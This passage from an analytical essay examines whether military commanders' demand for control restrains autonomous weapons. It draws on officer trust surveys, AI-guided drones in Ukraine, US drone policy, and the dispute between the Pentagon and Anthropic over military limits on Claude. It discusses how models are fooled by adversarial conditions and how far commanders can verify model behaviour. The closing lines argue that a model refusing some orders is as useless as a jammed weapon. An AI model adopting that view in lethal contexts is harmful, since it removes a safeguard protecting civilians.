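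All five help the officer understand the robot rather than stop it. Galliott and Wyatt found that reliable, transparent decisions and a real ability to monitor the robot mattered more to these future officers than ease of use. This fits the history of missiles and torpedoes, whose users gave up the ability to recall a weapon more readily than the ability to predict what it would do, but the cadets never had to choose between the two.

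### Senior officers and a choice of features

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the most useful experiment for separating these preferences. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Most were aged 36 to 55. He asked them to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy.

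Lushenko used a conjoint design, in which each description combines features at random so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each one separately. The descriptions varied nine features, including how much a person controls the technology, how precise it is, how many civilians it kills, how many soldiers it saves, who regulates it and which other country has it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

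Fully autonomous technology scored 0.59, the lowest of the three levels of control. Technology controlled jointly by a person and a machine scored highest, at 0.68, and manually operated technology scored in between, so the officers did not simply prefer more human control. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is modest, at about a third of one step on the original five-point scale.

Almost every average score that Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* is on the trusting side of neutral (0.5 on his scale), although he sums up military opinion as questioning the merits of teaming people with machines. The officers sound warier in their written comments than in their scores, and one wrote that AI should never have the "final GO/NOGO decision".

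The question described a military technology that an army uses in the field, although the title refers to the war room and Lushenko presents the study as being about strategic decisions. The study is therefore better evidence about weapons than its title suggests. But it measures trust, and an officer can distrust a technology and still recommend buying it.

Evidence from other groups of officers is thinner. Kahn and colleagues, whose experiment appears below, describe Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) as part of a literature that finds military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) found that senior British officers weigh much the same considerations as the American officers he studied. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed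 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, but they asked whether AI in war is ethically acceptable, not whether a commander can control it.

### Control, morality and law

Officers may want human supervision for moral or legal reasons, which would not support the control argument. The Australian cadets' answers fit the control explanation better than the moral one. When asked about 13 risks, 86% rated the accuracy of targeting as important, 83% safety and 75.5% the loss of human control, but only 59.4% accountability. The risk they dismissed most often was a possible conflict with their service's values. By contrast, in a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which covered Australia and other countries, the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that machines should not be allowed to kill. The two surveys used different questions, so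 the contrast is only suggestive.

The cadets' ratings also don't show what a cadet would give up to avoid a risk, because each cadet rated every risk separately and could call all of them important. A cadet who believes that only a human being may decide to kill might well rate "loss of human control" as important for that moral reason.

Lushenko varied legal oversight. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, the same amount that full autonomy lowered it, and American regulation raised it nearly as much. He suggests that approval from higher authorities may also shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. In this experiment, law affected trust about as much as control did, which is a problem for an argument that treats officers' wish for control as a substitute for law.

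Harm to civilians mattered more than either. Trust fell by 0.31 when a technology killed the largest number of civilians instead of between none and two. The largest number was very high (one officer wrote of 1,000 to 2,000 deaths), so the effect partly reflects the range Lushenko chose. But trust also fell once civilian deaths exceeded about 20, however much the technology contributed to the mission. The cadets gave similar answers. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as important, while fewer than 12% rated reducing harm to enemy fighters as important.

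These answers conflict with the prediction that commanders will protect their own troops more strictly than civilians. The officers may sincerely believe in the laws of war they were trained in, or they may have answered this way because the civilians were imaginary. Some of Lushenko's respondents were willing to trade off civilian lives. One would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

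### A better weapon, or a less scrupulous enemy

Officers might prefer human control only because they assume autonomous weapons work badly. If so, their preference would fade as the weapons improved. Only some of the main studies can test this.

| Study | Respondents | Human control | Performance or stakes | What the enemy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Schneider | About 450 US controllers and observers, 2014–15 | Crewed or remotely piloted aircraft | Different combat situations | Not varied |
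| Galliott and Wyatt | More than 800 Australian cadets, 2019 | Four levels | Not varied | Not varied |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers, 2023 | Three levels | Precision, casualties, value to the mission | Whether China, Russia or another country has the technology |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 2025 | Not varied, since a person always decides | Whether advice is right, and how much testing the adviser has had | Not varied |

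Lushenko's results show how much performance can make up for lost control. Raising precision from the lowest level he used to the highest increased trust by 0.11, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.09. If the two effects add up, officers would trust a very precise autonomous technology slightly more than a less precise one under shared control. For autonomous strikes, trust fell by 0.12, which roughly cancels the gain from precision. One officer described this tradeoff, wanting precision "above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable.

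Officers therefore still prefer control when the weapon improves, but a large enough improvement can outweigh that preference. Galliott and Wyatt cite a similar but larger shift among civilians. In a 2016 experiment by Horowitz, the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

The officers in Lushenko's study trusted military AI equally whether the other country using it was China, Russia, France or Saudi Arabia. He had expected their trust to rise when an adversary had the technology. Still, some officers trusted it less when China had it, and one reasoned that China might have developed counters to it.

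That result is only weak evidence about whether commanders loosen their limits when a rival does. The officers learned that an enemy had the same technology, but not that the enemy had stopped supervising it or was winning as a result. The racing models also describe pressure on what a force deploys, not on what its officers trust.

### When people trust the machine too much

Officers who rely too heavily on a machine may not notice that they are losing control of it. In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and those with the most judged it more accurately. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence.

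Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet went through the same steps:

1. The cadet learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five.
2. In ten further rounds, the cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
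3. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion. The cadet learned that the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and that it was either extensively tested or still in testing. Chance decided whether the advice was right.
4. The cadet kept or changed the first answer.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a person could check the answer by looking, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

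The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but other explanations are possible. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve, so the cadets needed advice less. The model adjusts for this difference in skill, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In addition, the public answered in 2022, before AI chatbots became widely familiar.

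Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, and officers should care about testing. But whether the advice was right was random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and in practice such claims often come from the company selling the product.

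The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that distrust is far more common than blind trust. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine possible conditions, about 524 rounds would have had AI advice, close to the 516 that the researchers count.

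Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew had full control over the decision and overrode it.

Over-reliance weakens the demand for control in two ways. Officers who overrate a weapon see less reason to limit it, like the commander in the worked example who underestimates the risk of an accident. Others may insist on approving every target and then approve whatever the machine proposes. Reliable machines can make both problems worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers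 may therefore be least vigilant with the weapons they trust most, and so least prepared for a rare failure.

Training seems able to help, if the West Point result holds up. But Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can undo the benefit, because an army can order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Their experiment could not detect people who fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

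### The gap between an answer and a decision

The participants in these studies had different amounts of experience with the decisions they were asked to imagine. Macdonald and Schneider's controllers directed air strikes as part of their job. Lushenko's officers had decades of service but were rating a fictional technology. The cadets had never commanded anyone in combat, and those at West Point took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The West Point experiment came closest to the pressure of combat because cadets had only seconds to answer, but their mistakes had no lethal consequences.

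Danger may strengthen a preference as well as weaken it. Lushenko cites a 2019 paper by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers favoured crewed aircraft over drones when troops were under fire. But those soldiers could choose the aircraft they trusted, and commanders often can't, as the shortages at Loos and in Phuoc Tuy showed. A survey in which officers rate a weapon by itself leaves out what other weapons they would have.

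It also leaves out other people's decisions. Galliott and Wyatt expect that a platoon whose lieutenant distrusts a robot will ignore it or leave it behind, whatever doctrine prescribes. If they are right, junior officers could restrain a weapon without anyone's permission, but the prediction rests on what cadets said before they commanded platoons. Lushenko thinks senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI when politicians and their own superiors order it, but will have some say over how the force develops it and trains people to use it.

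A harder test would make officers in a war game choose between a weapon that waits for human approval and one that does not. The organisers could jam the radio link in some games and tell some players that the enemy had stopped requiring human approval. Players who chose badly would lose simulated soldiers, and perhaps the game. If experienced officers kept choosing the supervised weapon even when it was making them lose, that would be much stronger evidence for the control argument than any rating of trust.

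## What armed forces field now

Armed forces already own weapons that can do more by themselves than their users allow, such as Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones. The company's Lattice software lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, according to Just Security. Anduril marketed them as working under an operator who watches and can step in, which would make them supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack, so they were reportedly being used as semi-autonomous weapons.

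The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Early versions could keep chasing a chosen target after losing radio contact, but operators flew them by hand until the final dive.

The users had autonomy available and chose not to use it, which seems like good evidence for the control argument, but they had other reasons for that choice. A service that operates a drone as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review that Pentagon rules require for autonomous weapons. A chief executive also has a commercial reason to say that people make the final decision.

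The technology may not have been good enough. Just Security attributes much of the restraint to remaining weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. An operator's veto can keep such a drone from hitting the wrong thing, but it doesn't make the drone more accurate.

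### Jamming and terminal guidance

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands travel by radio. An enemy jammer near the target can drown out both signals, so the pilot loses control and the drone crashes or flies on unguided. At long range, hills and the curve of the earth can also cut the link.

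Both sides have responded with terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains how it works:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and, while the video still works, selects an object on the screen.
2. Software on the drone follows that object from one image to the next.
3. If the link fails, the software steers the drone into the object.

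The newspaper compares this to the focus tracking in a decent camera. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, it spread first because narrow, predictable tasks such as homing and target locking need little computing power and can run on a cheap drone. One Ukrainian company sells a module for about $70.

Drones that guide themselves seem to hit their targets far more often than manually flown ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate at 70% to 80% for self-guided drones and 10% to 20% for manually flown ones. It also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a 15% success rate means about seven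 launches per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two. But both claims may come from the same interviewees, and the study notes that Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the company that sells the $70 module, gave The Kyiv Independent almost the same figures. He said one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, but he called the results preliminary and has a commercial interest in them. Pilots also report that the guidance helps. Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quotes a pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, who struck what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have hit it without the guidance.

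If the CSIS figures are even roughly right, a commander who insisted on human steering until impact would lose 70% to 90% of the hits. Most commanders would not accept that loss, and Ukrainian and Russian forces did not. This matches the prediction about jamming, that forces loosen their limits where those limits most reduce their effectiveness.

But they gave up rather little control in exchange. Kyiv Post describes a homing module that, according to its maker, can lock on to a stationary target from up to 500 metres and a moving one from up to 150 metres, at speeds of up to 120 kilometres an hour. At that speed, 500 metres takes 15 seconds. A person still chooses the target and loses only the chance to change course during those seconds, much as a fighter pilot does after firing a guided missile. According to CSIS, the best systems can lock on from two kilometres away, which would extend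 the time without control to about a minute.

Some units chose to keep the link instead. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that jammers cannot block, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade, which had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, that the technology was "still raw, unfinished tech" and that he expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. The cable adds weight and can snag, so units that use it accept these drawbacks to keep full control. This may be the best evidence from Ukraine that soldiers value control, or it may only mean that a good pilot with a clear picture hits more targets than the software does.

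### From locking on to searching

A drone that flies the last 500 metres to a tank its pilot selected is very different from one that searches for tanks on its own, and there are several levels of autonomy between them.

| Step | What a person decides | What the software does | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Everything until impact | Nothing | 10–20% of attacks, according to CSIS |
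| Lock-on | The individual target | Steers the last stretch | 70–80%, from the same interviews |
| Lock-on with recognition | Roughly where to aim | Moves the aim to a kind of object it has learned | Pilots' and sellers' accounts |
| Search for one known target | The target, from earlier photographs | Flies there and finds it | Tests only |
| Search of an area | The area, and perhaps the kind of target | Finds, chooses and attacks | Disputed reports |

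Mex described the third step to Hunder. His system has a memory trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places his mark from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts it to the vehicle there. He still chooses the target, but if two vehicles are close together, the software could move the mark to the wrong one.

The Kyiv Independent reports that the American company Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly tested the fourth step in western Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the car. In combat, a unit would have had little idea where the drone was during those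 20 minutes.

Operation Spiderweb combined human target selection with onboard guidance. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched quadcopters from trucks deep inside Russia at bombers parked on airfields. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but Just Security reports that each drone could adjust its path after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact. No Ukrainian troops were near the airfields, so fear of fratricide can't explain why people chose the targets. Planners had one chance at rare and expensive aircraft and probably trusted people to choose the best ones, so human control served accuracy as well as caution.

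The clearest claim that a drone has chosen human targets by itself comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He told New Scientist that his aircraft had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial with no link to an operator, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the company sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two soldiers died. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, published in the same journal in August 2026, still treated the trial as unconfirmed. The drones sent back no video, so proof would have to come from other drones or people on the ground.

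Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. The reason may be that Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of targeting, or that the results were poor. Two deaths from ten drones compares badly with the hit rates of drones aimed by people, although the ten may also have struck equipment. Several hundred civilians were still living in nearby Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, and drones with those instructions would have attacked any they encountered.

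Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, is the other main candidate. Ukrainian intelligence considers it autonomous, but outside experts describe it inconsistently. In its 2026 paper on autonomy, CSIS states that nobody has fielded autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still choose the target and the drone then pursues it. Engineers can learn from a wrecked drone what its software can do, but probably not which mode its crew had chosen.

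The same difficulty applies to the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Analysts who think it chose its own targets there rely on a report by United Nations investigators that such drones had attacked without a data connection to an operator. But a drone following an object its pilot selected also keeps flying if the connection fails, so the lack of a connection is weak evidence that the drone chose its own targets. The manufacturer denies that it did, and no public evidence settles the dispute.

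### Recognition, friendly fire and the abort button

Soldiers who have used AI targeting complain mostly that it misses targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see, even Russian tanks in open fields, although the software had been trained on plenty of such footage. He thought this would improve with time. Stepanenko said that after Spiderweb the Russians tried to make detection harder by putting tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft, so that the aircraft would no longer match the images stored in a drone.

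Telling friend from foe is harder still. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the 2026 CSIS paper, told The Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blamed the cheap analogue cameras that recorded most of the training footage. Both armies also use the same types of Soviet-designed tanks. Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were uneasy about autonomous weapons, especially if mistakes would lead to friendly fire.

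One way to avoid hitting friendly troops is to let a drone search only where there are none. Svitan, a Ukrainian analyst, told the Ukrainian news site Komersant that "Terminator" software takes over when a drone loses contact. He said crews use it well beyond their own positions, so it poses no danger to friendly forces. In Scharre's terms, such a drone is "fail-deadly" because it may attack new targets after losing contact. Svitan was describing the practice from outside, and a drone with poor navigation could still wander back. If he is right, the limit protects the force's own soldiers but not civilians behind enemy lines.

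Ukraine is stricter with its long-range drones, which cross hundreds of kilometres of Russia. The Kyiv Independent says there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let them choose their own targets, because they spend so much time over cities and civilians. This restriction protects Russian civilians, so it counts against the prediction that forces care mainly about their own people. It is also easy to keep, because a drone needs only the location of a fixed target such as a refinery.

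Soldiers seem to ask for an abort function less often than the control argument would suggest. The maker of the module that Kyiv Post describes says it can cancel a mission in flight, but its advertising emphasizes that the drone can strike on its own when communication fails. An abort command sent by radio cannot work once jamming has cut the link. None of the soldiers whom Hunder and Euromaidan Press quote asks for an abort function. They want the drone to reach its target and to see what a good pilot would see, much as missile crews wanted reliability more than the ability to recall a missile.

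### Immature technology or settled preference

CSIS concluded in its study of Ukraine that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology had not developed far enough. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. Hunder found that by late 2025 Ukraine had dozens of AI targeting systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones each. The officials who told CSIS that people make every decision to attack also said they wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else.

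Ukrainian commanders have strong reasons to want drones that need less human control. Russia has roughly three times as many soldiers, and the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take its people out of direct combat. CSIS found in 2026 that one FPV strike can occupy three to six people, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and the commander who approves the attack. Russia's Rubicon drone unit hunts those crews. The argument that commanders' demand for control restrains military AI depends on control protecting their own side, but in Ukraine the crews who provide that control are targets, and more autonomous drones could keep them farther from the front.

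People who build the drones also cite technical limits more often than principle. Andriy Chulyk, who co-founded a company that makes guidance modules, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, noting that even Tesla, with ten years and enormous resources, had not built a reliable self-driving car. Azhnyuk thought one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but did not expect mass use any time soon. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely, and expected adoption to grow within 18 months. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said AI was in use almost everywhere but "can make mistakes".

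Observers therefore can't learn much about commanders' preferences from the fact that people still approve attacks, because a commander who values human judgment and one who is waiting for better software give the same orders today. We could tell them apart only if a commander badly needed a weapon that recognised targets reliably and still chose to hold it back. Ukraine's commanders badly need such weapons, but the ones they have are not yet reliable enough.

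Interceptor drones may provide an early test of why armed forces keep people in control. Ukraine needs large numbers of them to bring down the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. The targets are machines, and software can react faster than a pilot when one swerves. Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI, unlike an American model built by a company of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. If forces let interceptors choose targets as soon as they work well, but keep people in charge of attacks on soldiers, they care about more than reliability. The distinction could still come from law or morality, though the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft would give commanders their own reason to stay involved.

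### American boats and drones in tests

The United States hasn't announced any offensive weapon that selects its own targets. Just Security found no reports of one, but it found no official denial either. It mentions one project, Whiplash, to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually become such weapons. American troops have encountered autonomous systems mainly in tests, some of which went badly.

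Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers.

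The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that in another test that May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their commands and stopped in the water. Stopping was a built-in safety response that protected against a runaway boat but left the boats adrift. Sailors warned in a written report that people could die if nobody fixed the problems. Anduril replied that it tests its products to find such faults.

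Both stories rely partly on internal documents and unnamed people, some of whom may favour other suppliers. Still, the sailors behaved as the control argument predicts, objecting in writing when a machine ignored its operators. After the other accidents, officials paused a contract with a different supplier, so the pause is no evidence that the sailors' objection changed anything. The Navy kept buying drone boats. Armies and navies treated gas and homing torpedoes in much the same way after accidents that hurt their own side.

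In June 2026 Hegseth gave one official, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, control over most drone programmes. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) lets this manager set safety standards, oversee operational tests, decide when a system is ready for mass production and halt the fielding of any system. In principle these powers could strongly restrain fielding, but the manager must also deliver drones quickly, under a memorandum in which Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the only officer among the named members of the manager's advisory board. Commanders, not the manager, still decide how units use drones in combat.

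### Counter-drone weapons and the price of delay

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons puts pressure on officials who can refuse requests. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), reviewers must treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov reports that if an office does not answer within 30 days, the requesting unit must notify Hegseth's staff. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change has created new risks.

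Hegseth reissued the counter-drone memorandum on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, writes that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body in charge of defence against drones. The corrected version deleted references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate legal and fielding reviews, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon didn't explain the changes.

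In this memorandum, commanders mostly ask for weapons. The objections come from safety reviewers, lawyers and radio-frequency managers, who protect the force from the effects of its own weapons. In the control argument, commanders are the ones who object. A jammer that stops a hostile drone can also cut off friendly radios, and a missile fired at a drone over a base comes down somewhere. The department's announcement, as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted it, adds that the memorandum does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. A reviewer must weigh that statement against a form on which only inaction counts as a risk.

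Officers on the task force support the change. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent that the task force would not accept a slow bureaucracy when facing a fast threat. In January its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, welcomed a similar step, Pentagon guidance that let base commanders act against drones beyond the edge of their bases (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). Their support was to be expected, since Hegseth created the task force. But unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a base commander with no means of stopping them probably supports the change too.

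### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September 2026 in a speech to junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead it. The armed forces have 11 such top-level commands, and the newest, Space Command, dates from 2019.

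Vincent obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets the timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and direct the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's buying powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president the choice of first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems, signed the memorandum. Their mission statement calls for building unmanned weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and does not mention testing them or keeping them under control.

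Hegseth can't create the command alone. According to The National Law Review, the president can establish it and notify Congress, but the Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The group that is supposed to help launch the command began with $225 million. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the group, but put the request in a separate spending bill with poor prospects.

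On 1 October Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the army and a civilian, ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems. He wanted units to have autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and equipment for breaching obstacles by the 2028 fiscal year. Civilian leaders have so far driven the American programme, whereas CSIS found that Ukraine's and Russia's systems grew out of requests from frontline units. Delta, the software that connects Ukraine's drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas.

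Public doubts about the command concern its organisation more than its weapons. John Ferrari, a retired major general, said that nobody on a panel of Pentagon leaders in October knew how to build one, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. Mark Cancian, an adviser at CSIS, thought the command could develop drones but should not operate them for every service, because drone crews must work closely with the troops around them. His concern was a field commander's control over his own drones, which a distant headquarters could take away as easily as a machine could.

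## AI models: limits set by commanders and limits built into the model

The guidance software on most Ukrainian attack drones does one narrow job, but armed forces also use AI models that do many different jobs. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Large language models learn patterns from an enormous amount of text and can then answer questions and analyse documents. If users connect Claude to other software, it can also carry out tasks by itself. Claude isn't a weapon, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites reports that American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran as part of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding possible targets.

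In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company could forbid some military uses of Claude. Both said they worried about what Claude might do, but only Anthropic wanted limits that a commander could not change.

### Why a trained model is hard to foresee

A contact mine follows a single rule. Older automated weapons, such as the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, follow many fixed "if this, then that" rules, all written by programmers. After an accident, engineers can therefore trace why the system acted as it did.

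Engineers train a model to recognise tanks by feeding it thousands of labelled pictures, while an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, so it may end up relying on the shape of a tank or on the muddy fields around the tanks in those pictures. Either approach would score well on similar pictures, and engineers can't simply look up which one the model uses.

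The difference shows when conditions change. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. It would still produce answers, and might attach high confidence to wrong ones. Operators of a model used outside its training conditions get no warning like the heat or noise that usually precedes an engine failure.

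Testing reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it. When n trials produce no failures, statisticians can be about 95% sure that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million, the standard for nuclear accidents.

Even then, the figure would apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Self-destructing mines proved less reliable on battlefields than on proving grounds, and a model that interprets whole scenes has to handle much more varied conditions than a mine does. If ten features of a scene can vary, such as light, weather and camouflage, and each has five forms, there are 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each combination once would show very little about how often the model fails in any of them.

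In war, the enemy also influences the conditions a model faces. A combination of conditions that fools the model might come up once in a million tests, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. Russian crews were looking for such a combination when they put tyres on their aircraft. Enemies may also corrupt the data from which a model learns. The American directive requires tests against enemies who adapt, but the testers have to guess what those enemies will try.

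A model can make fewer mistakes than a person and still be hard to predict. Commanders cannot plan around the mistakes it does make because nobody knows where they will occur.

### What a commander can check

Anthropic's California lawsuit against the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed public account of what an armed force can check in a commercial model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

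Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to one of its main contractors. After that, the company can't change the model, switch it off or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself either. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software, so each new version is a newly trained model. Before the department approves a new version, its staff and the companies that host the model test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's.

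An officer can therefore confirm which version of a model a unit has, how it performed in tests, and that its maker can't access it, but not how it will respond to requests unlike the test prompts or whether training left a habit that no test triggered. ARI wants Congress to make suppliers report known failures, training data and suitable uses on a standard form before they win a contract. The form would help officers avoid conditions in which a model is known to fail, but it would leave out failures that haven't been discovered.

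Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a March 2026 memorandum that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to support the claim of outside control, and the undisputed evidence was that a deployed model stays the same. It can still lose accuracy as the war changes, for instance when the enemy fields new vehicles.

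Michael's argument about the black box was stronger, but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying such models from other companies and pressing for faster adoption. If officials had insisted on being able to predict what a system would do, they would have had to be wary of all these models.

### What a demand for control selects for

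A buyer who wants control will prefer a model that keeps to its assigned task, stops when told and does what its user asks. Developers who compete for such buyers have a reason to build models with these qualities, which make attacks on unintended targets less likely.

Commanders who want controllable weapons have no clear reason to want a model that refuses some orders, because in battle a weapon that will not fire is as useless to them as one that has jammed.

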